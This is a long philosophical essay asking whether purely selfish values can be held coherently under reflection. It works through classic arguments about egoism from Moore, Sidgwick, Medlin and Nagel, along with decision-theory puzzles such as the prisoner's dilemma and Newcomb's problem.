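# Can purely selfish values be held coherently under reflection?

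## What selfish values are, and three ways they could fail on reflection

A person has purely selfish values if the only thing they care about for its own sake is how well their own life goes. They may care about many other things as means to that. For example, Ruth, a shopkeeper, gives honest change because it brings customers back, looks in on the old man next door because he takes in her parcels in return, and pays towards the village school because a good school holds up the price of her house. She values these benefits only because they make her own life go better, and she sees no point in helping when she would get nothing back.

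Most people would not much like Ruth, but that doesn't settle whether her values could survive her own careful thought. Suppose she had plenty of time to work through the arguments. Could she keep the same values without contradicting herself, running out of reasons, or finding that she would rather want something else?

The question is old. The ancient Greek moralists largely took it for granted that a person's strongest reason is always to advance their own well-being, and tried to show that being virtuous serves that end. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not see how to prove the egoist wrong. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that egoism contradicts itself, and Derek Parfit challenged it again in 1984 with arguments about time and personal identity. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it wants, came to it later through puzzles about people who are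 copied and players who reason alike.

### Three kinds of egoism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes three theses. Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Ethical egoism is the claim that I morally ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it maximizes my self-interest. Rational egoism drops the word "morally" and so concerns what a person has most reason to do. The "because" matters in both of the last two, since someone who believes that God rewards every kind act may expect kindness always to serve her self-interest and still think it is right for some other reason.

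Ruth can exist whether or not everyone is like her, and the evidence is that not everyone is. The psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments on people who felt strong empathy for someone in need. They still helped when they could easily escape the unpleasant feeling, when they believed nobody would know, and when Batson gave them grounds to feel less guilty about refusing. Each result counts against a selfish explanation of the help. An egoist can look for another explanation that Batson did not test, but the thesis that everyone is purely selfish looks weak.

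Psychological egoism, even if true, also would not settle what anyone ought to do. Some philosophers have thought it would make ethical egoism pointless or even false, since it makes no sense to tell people to do only what serves them if they can do nothing else. Tilley (2025), in *Psychological Egoism and Ought-Implies-Can*, replies that this argument confuses two senses of "can". A driver whose attention has wandered lacks the beliefs he would need to form the intention to brake at a red light, but he still has the option of braking and is still obliged to do it. Psychological egoism limits the intentions people can form with the beliefs they have, but obligation requires only that the act be an option.

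Selfish values differ from all three theses because they are wants, not claims. Ruth might hold selfish values and have no opinion about how other people should live. A philosopher might accept rational egoism yet love his children for their own sake, and think himself unreasonable whenever he acted on that love. The main rival to rational egoism is the instrumental theory of rationality, on which a person ought to do whatever best satisfies their preferences, selfish or not. The two theories imply much the same advice for Ruth but opposite advice for the philosopher. So an argument that refutes rational egoism does not automatically count against Ruth's values, unless she relies on that theory to justify them.

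### What counts as a person's welfare

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a life to go well for the person living it. Parfit's 1984 classification of their theories is the standard one, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader one. On hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On desire theories, it is getting what one wants. Robert Nozick illustrates the difference with a thought experiment, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, in which a machine gives you, for life, the experience of writing a great novel. You may enjoy every minute, but you wanted to write the novel, and you haven't. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person, and not merely because the person enjoys or wants them.

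An egoist can hold any of these accounts, and her choice will affect how she lives. If virtue is on the list, as it was for Aristotle, she has a selfish motive to be just and brave, and her life may look much like a good person's. But it is hard to convince someone like Ruth that her own welfare lies in helping other people if all her preferences favour ignoring their troubles and none of those preferences rests on a false belief.

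An egoist can use a desire theory of welfare only if it restricts which desires count. One soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and another pushes a comrade onto a grenade to save himself. Both do what they most want. If welfare is the satisfaction of all one's desires, both serve their own interest and are equally selfish, as is everyone who acts on purpose, so the word "selfish" no longer distinguishes between motives. The usual solution is to count only self-regarding desires, such as the desire for one's own pleasure. Philosophers disagree about exactly where that class ends, but the desire that one's comrades survive falls outside it.

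May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, traces the mistake to the word "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, whereas a person is satisfied when they feel content. All deliberate action aims to satisfy one of the agent's own desires, but it does not follow that the agent is seeking contentment. May also prefers "self-interested" to "selfish", because "selfish" implies blame and nobody would blame a tired person for wanting a nap that inconveniences no one. This report uses "selfish" without implying blame, so the term covers Ruth's wish for a nap as well as her indifference to her neighbour.

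### Consistency, support and stability

Ruth's values face three tests. One is consistency, which applies to what she asserts. A desire on its own contradicts nothing, but to defend her desires Ruth has to make claims. She has to claim that her own welfare gives her reason to act, and perhaps also that other people's welfare gives them reason to act but gives her none. She passes if all her claims can be true together.

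That is a low bar. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows everything relevant about the lives open to her and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Her outlook need not contain any contradiction, and she may not wish to lose the desire. Yet most people who hear of her want to know what reason there is to live that way. Under the test of support, Ruth faces the same question. She favours one person out of billions, and she passes if some reason for favouring that person survives scrutiny. Followers of the instrumental theory will object that nobody owes a reason for their final preferences, including the grass-counter. They have a point, but if final preferences need no reasons, Ruth has no grounds for calling the soldier who dies for his comrades unreasonable.

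Ruth's values are stable if she would leave things as they are when given the chance to choose her own values or bind her later self. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, a forum where much recent work on the subject began, gives an example of instability that involves only the person choosing. Someone values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks. Offered $100 in a year or $200 in a year and a week, the same person much prefers the $200. These preferences don't contradict each other at any single moment, but they shift as the date approaches, and a person who saw this coming would commit to the larger sum now if they could. The article calls this condition dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent given the chance to commit early would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make at the time.

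Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, mentions money held in escrow, public promises, being tied to a mast, and, for an agent with access to its own motives, direct rewiring as ways to commit. Only rewiring has to change the agent's values. Ruth could use the other methods repeatedly for profit and remain just as selfish.

There is a general argument that Ruth would never want to change her own values, because a later self with different values would pursue different things, which would be worse by her present values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the safety of advanced AI, traces the argument to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Omohundro and gives the conditions under which it holds. The agent must judge possible futures by its current values, be able to predict how a change in itself would alter its behaviour, and not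 have values that favour the change. Ruth seems to meet all of these. But the argument also assumes that, without such a change, her later self would want the same thing she wants now. This is doubtful if Ruth is about to be copied, because her two later selves will each want the best for a different person.

### "Me", "my" and the reasons that go with them

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the agent prefers it. Ruth's function depends only on her own welfare. If a stranger's welfare changes and hers doesn't, the number stays the same.

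Philosophers call the reasons she recognizes agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the idea with a telephone call. If my reason to call a friend is that it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral. Calling a stranger would do as well if it made them just as happy, and anyone who could bring about that happiness has the same reason. If my reason is that the call would make *my friend* happy, it refers back to me, and you may not share it. "It would be good for me" also refers back to me, so it is agent-relative too.

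A value is indexical if it is stated with a word like "I", "here" or "now", so that its object depends on who holds it, and where and when. Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists in different countries who both believe "my country, right or wrong". They hold the same creed, word for word, but want opposite things. So do two selfish people who both think "everything to me!", even if one is a perfect copy of the other. In May's example, a man sees someone with burning hair and wants, for its own sake, to help him, not realizing that he is looking into a mirror. The person he wants to help is himself, but the desire is not egoistic, because he does not think of that person as himself.

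So Ruth's final value is "let me do well" rather than "let Ruth do well", which a devoted friend could also hold. Discussing his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, the programmer Wei Dai insisted that by selfishness he meant caring about a particular individual "that happens to be myself", and not simply about a particular individual. In ordinary life the two pick out the same person, so the difference doesn't matter. But Armstrong warns that in cases of copying and memory loss selfishness is "not actually clearly defined", and that different ways of making it precise lead to different decisions.

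### The prisoner's dilemma and three ways of deciding

The best-known trouble for self-interested agents is the prisoner's dilemma. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has two bank robbers in separate cells, each of whom can confess or keep silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent. With the payoffs that the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses, and with "cooperate" for silence and "defect" for confession, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

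| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than cooperating, since each would average only 2.5. Unselfish people can have the same problem. Two reformers devoted to different causes would face the same payoffs if the numbers measured progress towards each one's cause.

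What a rational player does here may depend on how they decide as well as on what they want. Decision theorists rank acts by expected utility, an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act and S ranges over the possible states of the world. Evidential and causal decision theory differ over the meaning of "P(S if A)". In evidential decision theory, it is the probability of the state *given* the act, so an act is rated higher if it is evidence of a good state, even if it does not cause that state. In causal decision theory, only what the act would bring about counts.

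Evidential and causal reasoners choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. An evidential reasoner values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so takes only the opaque box. A causal reasoner takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case.

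An agent is reflectively consistent only if, by its own standards, it would change neither its values nor its way of deciding. A selfish agent that fails this test may do so because of its decision theory, not its selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that a defender of the theory can concede that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, while still holding that taking one box is irrational. That person has a motive to change how they decide, whether they would spend the million on themselves or on famine relief.

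Dai's updateless decision theory aims to remove this kind of regret. An updateless agent keeps following the policy that looked best before it made any observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability that it is high. The higher the probability he states, the more she pays. Once she has drawn a low card, she does best to show it and pay nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, she will lose an average of 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides even her low cards, and she does so only to save herself money.

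*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats whether an agent is updateless as a separate choice from whether it reasons causally or evidentially. Together, the two choices determine how the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its twin. The twins think alike, so their decisions tend to match, though neither decision causes the other. An updateless agent cooperates with its twin if it reasons evidentially and defects if it reasons causally. The case for cooperating is weaker between ordinary strangers, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends defection when neither player knows much about how the other decides.

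## Two egoists and one seat: does egoism contradict itself?

Ruth and Sam arrive at the box office for a hockey game and find only one seat left. Both would enjoy the game, and both care only about their own welfare. Since each would be better off with the seat, rational egoism implies that Ruth ought to take it and that Sam ought to take it too, although only one of them can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to present a common charge against egoism, that it recommends an impossible state of affairs. To see whether it does, suppose the game is worth 1 to whoever watches it and 0 to whoever doesn't:

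| | Value to Ruth | Value to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth gets the seat** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sam gets the seat** | 0 | 1 |
| **The seat stays empty** | 0 | 0 |

An egoist uses the first column to work out what Ruth ought to do and the second to work out what Sam ought to do. The table has no column for how good each outcome is overall, and no row in which both get the seat. The egoist therefore claims that Ruth ought to take the seat and that Sam ought to take it. These claims don't contradict each other, because they are about different people, and the egoist never denies that Ruth ought to take the seat.

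The critic therefore needs an extra principle to join the two claims. Richmond Campbell offered one in 1972. He held that if two people each morally ought to do something in a given situation, it must be logically possible for both to do it. Now suppose that Ruth's best option is to take the seat and Sam's is to stop her. Ethical egoism implies that each ought to take their best option, but it is impossible for both to do so. By Campbell's principle, ethical egoism is therefore false.

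Philosophers tried many times in the 1960s and 1970s to show that egoism is inconsistent, and Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, considers Campbell's attempt the most challenging. He answers it with a story about a climber. If Mel reaches the top of a mountain, his mother will give two million dollars to good charities. Nell could stop him by taking vital gear from his backpack, and if she did, Mel's father, who worries about his safety, would give thirty million. Nell won't do it, and Mel knows she won't. Mel would therefore do the most good he can by climbing, and Nell would do the most good she can by stopping him. A utilitarian, who thinks people ought to produce as much welfare as possible for everyone, has to accept that Mel ought to climb and that Nell ought to stop him. So Campbell's principle would refute utilitarianism along with egoism. Tilley suspects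 that the principle gets its appeal from a bad inference, because "Mel ought to climb and Nell ought to stop him" does not imply that it ought to be the case that Mel climbs and Nell stops him.

The two pairs still differ. Mel and Nell share an aim, and their duties clash only because Nell won't do her part. Ruth and Sam would clash even if both did what egoism requires. A theory can leave such a dispute unsettled without contradicting itself, though anyone who thinks a moral theory must settle conflicts of interest will count this against ethical egoism.

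Kurt Baier imagined a case in which it is in A's interest to kill B and in B's interest to kill A. *Baier*, a summary of his argument, explains that A's attempt then seems right, because A ought to make it, but also wrong, because it prevents B from doing what B ought to do. This argument works only if it is always wrong to prevent people from doing what they ought to do. Nell's case suggests otherwise, and Tilley thinks the assumption may confuse an act's having something wrong about it with its being wrong all things considered. A rational egoist can deny the assumption, because under egoism the fact that Sam ought to go to the game gives Ruth no reason to get out of his way.

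Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, finds a different kind of inconsistency, which concerns advice. Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, while Brian wants to go only if Jane is there. If both go or neither does, Jane has chosen wrongly by her own standards, and if only one goes, Brian has chosen wrongly by his, so no pair of choices suits them both. Gauthier says the problem has no simple resolution. Game theorists would have each of them choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. The difficulty comes from how their preferences combine, and it would remain if Jane and Brian wanted these things for the sake of rival charities.

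### Moore's refutation

G. E. Moore thought the trouble lay in the phrase "my own good". His argument, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), goes as follows when applied to Ruth:

1. Ruth holds that her own good is the only thing she ought to aim at for its own sake, and that the same is true of everyone else and their own good.
2. A good thing can belong to Ruth, but its goodness can't. When she calls watching the game "my good", she can only mean that her watching it is good.
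3. Whatever is good is good absolutely. Nothing can be good for one person only, just as nothing can exist for one person only.
4. If it is good absolutely that Ruth watches the game, everyone has as much reason to aim at her watching it as she has.
5. So if Ruth's good is the only thing she ought to aim at, it is the only thing anyone ought to aim at. It is the sole good.
6. By the same reasoning, Sam's good is the sole good, and so is everyone else's. But many different things cannot each be the only good thing there is.

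Moore wrote that nobody could want a more complete refutation of any theory. Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, reports that Moore's argument seems to have convinced few people and names Hastings Rashdall as an exception.

H. A. Prichard objected to the first step on the grounds that an egoist need not mention "my good". She can say instead that each person ought to aim at their own *happiness*, which is how Henry Sidgwick, Moore's main target, usually put it. Moore could reply that if Ruth's happiness isn't good, she has no reason to pursue it, and if it is good, everyone has an equal reason to pursue it. So rewording the first step helps Ruth only if she can also resist one of the later steps.

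J. L. Mackie and Michael Smith object to the second and third steps. They treat "good for me" as a single concept and think Moore was wrong to split it into "good" and "mine". If watching the game is good for Ruth, that gives her a reason to watch it but implies nothing about what Sam should do. Moore considered four meanings of "good for him": that the thing will belong only to him, that it is the only thing he ought to aim at, that he desires it or thinks it good, or that it is fitting for him to aim at it. He argued that on each reading the thing is either part of the universal good or not a rational end. The list omits the meaning an egoist wants, that the thing gives the egoist a reason to act. Moore could not accept that meaning because he assumed that only absolute good can justify an action, which the egoist disputes.

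C. D. Broad granted Moore absolute goodness but rejected the fourth step. Broad's egoist agrees that equally pleasant states of mind are equally good, whoever has them, but adds that each person is properly concerned only with the good things in their own mind. Prichard made a similar point: whether I ought to promote A's good or B's can depend on how I am related to them, as well as on how much good I would do. Both deny what Broad called the "purely teleological view", on which the right act is always the one with the best results. So do many people who are not egoists, such as those who think you should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Prichard himself thought a man could be right to do less good in order to benefit his own father.

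Bertrand Russell found the teleological view too obvious to need proof. If good is worth pursuing, he thought, it can hardly matter who enjoys it, and a man who cares only about his own good might as well care on Sundays only about his future Sundays. Derek Parfit later built a separate argument on this comparison between people and times. By 1912 Moore no longer relied only on the argument that egoism contradicts itself. In *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his book *Ethics*, he treats egoism as the one remaining objection to his theory that people ought always to do what has the best total consequences.

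The disagreement is about when one person's reason is also a reason for others. Gauthier describes two possible rules. On Moore's, if one person has a reason to choose P over Q, so does anyone else who can choose between them. On Gauthier's weaker rule, a reason depends on some relation between the person and the options, and only people who stand in that relation share the reason. Suppose Gauthier would be more likely to survive if a nuclear waste dump were in the Antarctic rather than in Allegheny County, where he lived. Moore's rule then gives everyone a reason to prefer the Antarctic, while Gauthier's gives each person a reason to prefer whichever site improves their *own* chances.

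Gauthier does not prove his rule, but he points out that if Moore were right, the standard theory of rational choice would also fail, because it lets the value of an outcome vary between choosers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Moore's argument, if sound, would refute agent-relative views in general. For example, a mother could not then have a special reason to feed her own child.

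So Ruth must reject the idea that a reason for her to pursue her happiness is equally a reason for everyone to pursue it. She can then no longer explain her concern for herself by saying that happiness is good and there should be more of it, because that explanation applies equally to Sam's happiness. If she follows Broad, she has to admit that Sam's enjoyment is as good as hers and still gives her no reason to do anything. If she follows Mackie and Smith, she avoids that admission, but she can't tell Sam that her enjoyment matters in any way that should concern him. Either way, she needs another explanation for why she favours herself, and it may turn out to be arbitrary.

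### Recommending egoism to a rival

Suppose Ruth believes all this and explains it to Sam in the ticket queue. If she convinces him, he will push harder for the seat. Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that an egoist who preaches egoism therefore acts against her own principle. Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* that Medlin meant someone who believes *everyone* ought to look after themselves as a matter of ultimate principle, not because general selfishness would make people happier. A person who merely intends to look after herself holds no moral theory for Medlin to refute. Medlin thought such indifference might be wicked but was not a "perverse morality".

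By itself, the point about preaching shows only that Ruth should keep quiet. A poker player can know the best way to play her opponent's hand and have good reason not to mention it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same comparison to explain how an egoist can believe that a rival ought to go to the game while hoping the rival stays home.

Medlin's deeper argument depends on his view of moral language. He thought that ultimate moral principles express the speaker's attitudes rather than state facts, and are meant to produce similar attitudes in the audience. On this view, if Ruth announces that everyone should look after only themselves, she expresses a desire to come out on top and indifference to Sam, but also a desire that Sam come out on top and indifference to herself. Medlin was careful to call these attitudes "inconsistent" and not "contradictory". They cannot all be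 satisfied, so they cannot guide anyone's actions.

John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist could instead express the hope that everyone *tries* to come out on top, much as a neutral spectator hopes for a hard-fought match. That hope is consistent, but Ruth doesn't share it, because she would rather Sam didn't try. A better reply for her is to treat egoism as a belief about reasons. Jesse Kalin, who defended egoism in the 1970s, stated it using an "all things considered" ought instead of a moral one. Ruth can believe that Sam ought, in that sense, to take the seat without wanting it to happen or saying it aloud.

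People who share Medlin's view that such judgments express attitudes can't give this reply. But James Dreier noticed that, for them, the same argument threatens every principle that gives different people different aims, not just egoism. One example is "parents should put their own children first".

The part of the publicity objection that survives is more about morality than logic. Ruth is unlikely to blame Sam for not being selfish enough, or to resent him when he takes the seat, and she can't justify herself to him by appealing to her own interests. If a moral theory has to support practices like blame, resentment and justification to others, ethical egoism may not count as one. Rational egoism isn't meant to be a moral theory, so Ruth can concede the point and remain a rational egoist.

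### Nagel and the impersonal standpoint

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that agent-relative reasons cannot stand on their own. Ruth thinks of herself as one person among many who are equally real, so she should be able to make any judgment about herself from the outside, as a judgment about a person called Ruth. When she thinks "I have a reason to take the seat", she accepts a justification for acting, and this gives her some motive to act. Nagel held that the impersonal judgment "Ruth has a reason to take the seat" must carry the same motive for whoever makes it. But if the reason is agent-relative, Sam can agree with that judgment and feel no inclination to help her. Nagel concluded that someone who recognizes only agent-relative reasons falls into a practical form of solipsism, the belief that nobody else is real, because even if she says that other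 people exist, she doesn't think about what to do as if they did.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* observes that assessing this argument means re-examining Nagel's claim that an impersonal judgment about reasons includes accepting a justification for acting. In some ordinary cases, such a judgment seems not to include this acceptance. Suppose Ruth gets her seat and hears an announcement that someone has left their car lights on. She agrees that the owner has a reason to go outside, but stays where she is. She never doubts that the owner is real, yet she gets up only when she realizes that the car is hers.

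Nagel gave up the argument after Nicholas Sturgeon criticized it in 1974. Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, tries to revive it with a thought experiment. An impersonal being knows every fact about everyone's experience and controls what everyone does. It has no reason to make person A favour A over B. The being then becomes A. Thomas argues that it learns nothing new and gains no new reason, because it already knew that A has a sense of being A.

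But someone can have a complete map of an arena, with every spectator marked, and still not know which way to walk until they find out which spectator they are. If "I am A" affects what it is sensible to do, it is hard to see why it could never affect what there is reason to do. The egoist also says that her reason comes from *being* A, not from new information, and the impersonal being was nobody in particular.

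In 1979 Nagel took a milder position in his Tanner Lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*. He now accepted that agent-relative reasons can be objective, since an outsider can understand them. If something is in Jones's interest and against Smith's, he wrote, Jones has a reason to want it to happen and Smith has the same reason to want it not to. Someone can accept this without wanting either of them to act on that reason. Ruth and Sam are in this situation at the box office, and Nagel described it without suggesting solipsism.

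Nagel still rejected egoism as a complete account of what people have reason to do, mainly because he thought pain was bad whoever felt it. But he no longer claimed to have shown that the egoist makes a logical mistake. He discussed David Hume's example of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Nagel said that such a man may not be contradicting himself or expecting anything false, but is "unreasonable nonetheless".

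Ruth's egoism, then, is at least consistent. She can believe without contradiction that she ought to take the seat, that Sam ought to take it too, that he is as real as she is and would enjoy the game as much, and that none of this gives her any reason to step aside. She would contradict herself only if she also accepted that her happiness is good absolutely and that whatever is good absolutely gives everyone an equal reason to promote it.

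## A stranger's pain: is there a reason to favour oneself?

Ruth is sitting in a dentist's waiting room with a toothache. A man she has never met is sitting opposite her, and his toothache is just as bad. She has one painkiller, which would work equally well for either of them. Nobody will ever know what she does with it, and she takes it herself.

Few people would blame Ruth, since the pains are equal and somebody has to go without. But she would also have taken it if the man's pain had been ten times worse. This is not contradictory, but she needs some explanation of why only her own pain should count in her choices.

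### Blue eyes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the egoist to someone who claims they ought to maximize the welfare of blue-eyed people and ignore everyone else. Unless this person can explain what is special about blue eyes, the claim looks arbitrary. Ruth's principle favours a group of one, and it looks just as arbitrary unless she can explain what is special about herself.

Ruth might answer that she simply prefers her own welfare. A preference is sometimes enough to explain a choice, as when someone buys anchovies because they like them. But if someone who favours blue-eyed people says "I just like them", most people will want a further reason, so Ruth has to show that her preference is more like a taste in food. Her answer also raises a problem for rational egoists. If preferences settle what people have reason to do, someone who cares most about strangers has reason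 to serve strangers, and someone who doesn't care about their own welfare has no reason to look after it. Those conclusions fit the instrumental theory of rationality and contradict rational egoism. Ruth can accept the instrumental theory because she wants only her own welfare.

Alternatively, she might say that some distinctions need no defence, and that these are the ones people don't ask anyone to defend. People do ask why blue eyes matter, but if Ruth says she took the painkiller because it would make her better off, hardly anyone asks why that matters. This is a good defence of the claim that Ruth has a reason to take the painkiller. It is a weaker defence of the claim that she has no reason at all to give it away, which people do question.

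### Sidgwick's two principles

Henry Sidgwick thought the egoist could appeal to the separateness of persons. He wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that common sense treats the difference between one person and another as "real and fundamental", and he inferred that each of us has an important kind of concern for our own life that we don't have for other lives. He could not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not also be fundamental to what it is rational for a person to aim at.

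Philosophers disagree about what he meant. The most natural reading is that he was pointing to plain facts, such as that Ruth has her own history and memories, and perhaps special access to her own mind. But a utilitarian accepts all of this and still tells her to relieve the worse pain. Some of these differences are also a matter of degree, since Ruth usually knows more about her own pain than about the man's but still knows something about his.

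On another reading, Sidgwick thought two points of view were not arbitrary, one's own and a completely impartial one, but that those of a family or a country were. It is hard to see why the points of view in between should be worse. Ruth is an individual, but she is also a member of a family, a village and a species. If the impartial point of view is special because it makes no distinctions between people, then her own point of view is as suspect as her village's.

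Shaver (2020) suggests in *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage* that Sidgwick was answering Arthur Schopenhauer, who rejected egoism because he believed individuals are not really separate. On this reading, Sidgwick claimed only that separate individuals exist. Egoism needs that to be true, but it doesn't follow that the separation should affect whose pain Ruth relieves.

So the passage doesn't give Ruth her explanation on any of these readings. In *The Decline of Egoism*, Shaver finds Sidgwick's positive case for egoism elsewhere. Sidgwick thought egoism was plausible, perhaps self-evident, and widely supported. But he found it no less plausible that people ought to produce the most happiness overall, whoever enjoys it. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, explains that Sidgwick distinguished three methods of ethics (egoism, impartial concern and a morality of intuitions) but held that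 only the first two are based in practical reason.

Sidgwick called the resulting conflict the dualism of practical reason. If the man's toothache is ten times worse than Ruth's, she should keep the painkiller according to egoism and hand it over according to utilitarianism. Sidgwick had no higher principle to decide between them. Earlier British moralists had tried hard to show that duty and self-interest never conflict, and many may have relied on God to guarantee that virtue was rewarded. Sidgwick thought that without this guarantee, egoism had not been refuted, but he would not give up impartial concern either.

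### The way pain feels

Thomas Nagel, who by 1979 was resting his case against egoism on the badness of pain, developed this thought in a book of 1986, and Stuart Rachels took it up in 2002. Applied to the waiting room, the argument goes like this:

1. Ruth has a reason to relieve her toothache.
2. What gives her this reason is the way the toothache feels.
3. The man's toothache feels the same.
4. So Ruth has a reason to relieve his toothache too.

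This argument resembles Moore's argument that whatever is good is good absolutely, but it needs only a claim about pain, not a general theory of goodness. Ruth can dispute the crucial second step by saying that the feeling gives her a reason only in combination with the fact that she is the one who has it. The argument's supporters will ask her to attend to her toothache. She wants it to stop because it is horrible, and the thought that it is hers doesn't seem to make it more horrible.

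It isn't clear that attending to a pain can settle this. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, distinguishes between knowing from the inside what a pain is like and knowing from the inside that it is bad. Ruth certainly knows what her toothache is like, but it is much less obvious that she could learn from feeling it who has a reason to stop it. The argument therefore makes her position less comfortable without refuting it. She has to hold that it matters whose pain it is, and she can't support this by describing the pain.

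Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, doubts that someone like Ruth is choosing herself over others. He is answering the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who asked why anyone should care so much about the one person whose beliefs they can know in a special way. Moran thinks this question assumes that people start by surveying everybody and then pick somebody out. In his example, a squirrel sees walnuts on a nearby branch and jumps. It needs to represent the tree and the nuts, but it doesn't also need to think that this particular squirrel's hunger deserves attention. Similarly, a hungry person wants relief from hunger, not for a certain person among billions to be fed.

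If Moran is right, Ruth shows no arbitrary preference when her toothache makes her go to her handbag, because she isn't preferring one person to another. But once she notices the man, considers both toothaches and decides that his doesn't count, she has made the kind of selection the squirrel never makes, and Setiya's question applies to her.

Setiya's own answer is that self-interest is a form of love. People may love themselves, whatever they are like, because they are human, and they may love anyone else for the same reason. This would permit Ruth to care about the man as well as herself, so it can't show that only she matters. Moran doesn't think self-interest is love. He mentions the film *Groundhog Day*, whose selfish hero says he doesn't even like himself when a woman tells him that he will never love anyone else.

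Moran, who is unsympathetic to egoism, revives a more direct objection to Ruth's values, from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If happiness consists in getting what you want, you can't want only your own happiness, because there would be nothing for the happiness to consist in. Ruth's values would then be empty, which is worse than arbitrary. John Rawls made a parallel point about a perfect altruist, who can achieve nothing unless other people want something for themselves. Ruth can reply that she wants particular things for herself, such as to play hockey, and counts getting them as part of her welfare. Butler also exempted the avoidance of pain from his argument, so even he would not have found Ruth's wish to be rid of her toothache empty.

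### The drowning child

Suppose Ruth walks past a pond where a child is drowning. Egoism may well give her a reason to pull the child out, because the parents might reward her and the village would think better of her. H. A. Prichard objected that egoism gives the wrong reason even when it supports the right action, since Ruth should help because the child needs help.

Shaver calls this the "grounds objection" and thinks it best explains why British philosophers stopped paying attention to egoism so soon after Sidgwick. He finds two claims in it. The first is that people have reasons to act besides their own interest, such as the fact that an act would help somebody or keep a promise. The second is that such facts sometimes make an act right. The first claim alone is enough to refute rational egoism, which allows only one basic kind of reason.

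Prichard stated the objection in terms of duty, so an egoist can easily reply that she is discussing only what a person has reason to do, not moral duty. A. C. Ewing answered this reply. He accepted that an act's making you happy is a good reason of some sort for doing it, but thought it just as clear that needlessly hurting someone is wrong because it hurts them. He also thought egoism appealed to philosophers because they like to bring everything under a single principle, and having found one genuine reason, they were tempted to treat it as the only one.

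Sanford (2021), in *Discrediting Egoism*, grants that nobody can refute egoism on its own terms and instead collects cases that make it hard to believe. In one, the director of an orphanage steals its donations for years while the children go hungry. At her trial she admits everything and defends herself by proving that she had good reason to expect the thefts to benefit her. In another, taking a lollipop sets off a device that will fill the world with disease and natural disasters a thousand years after the taker's death, and nobody will ever find out who did it. According to egoism, someone who likes lollipops and has nothing to lose by taking this one ought to take it.

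Sanford describes the judgments such cases rely on as virtually universal. Yet when Sanford surveyed 64 undergraduates near the start of their philosophy courses, 26.6% said egoism was true and another 26.6% said perhaps it was. Some might have answered differently after hearing the lollipop case, but the results give reason not to assume that everyone already rejects egoism.

An egoist will say that the grounds objection begs the question, because it assumes that the child's need is a reason, which she denies. Shaver replies that Prichard was mainly addressing people who used egoism to *justify* ordinary morality, by showing that doing your duty is in your interest. Ordinary morality includes beliefs about why we should help, so these egoists can't reject such beliefs. Ruth can, because she isn't trying to justify ordinary morality. But then she is telling most people that they are wrong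 about something they are very confident of, and she owes them an argument whose premises are more credible than the belief she wants them to give up. Shaver admits that the objection doesn't work against an egoist who doesn't share the intuition.

In her 2010 book *The Beloved Self*, Alison Hills argues that a critic of egoism may start from the premise "I have a reason to help, whether or not it benefits me", as long as she hasn't inferred it from the falsity of egoism. The premise may simply be self-evident. If an equally intelligent and well-informed egoist rejects it, Hills thinks only the egoist has to suspend judgment. On her view, egoists want knowledge, which requires them to take account of equals who disagree, while moralists mainly want the ability to reach true moral conclusions for themselves, which does not require them to give weight to other people's conclusions.

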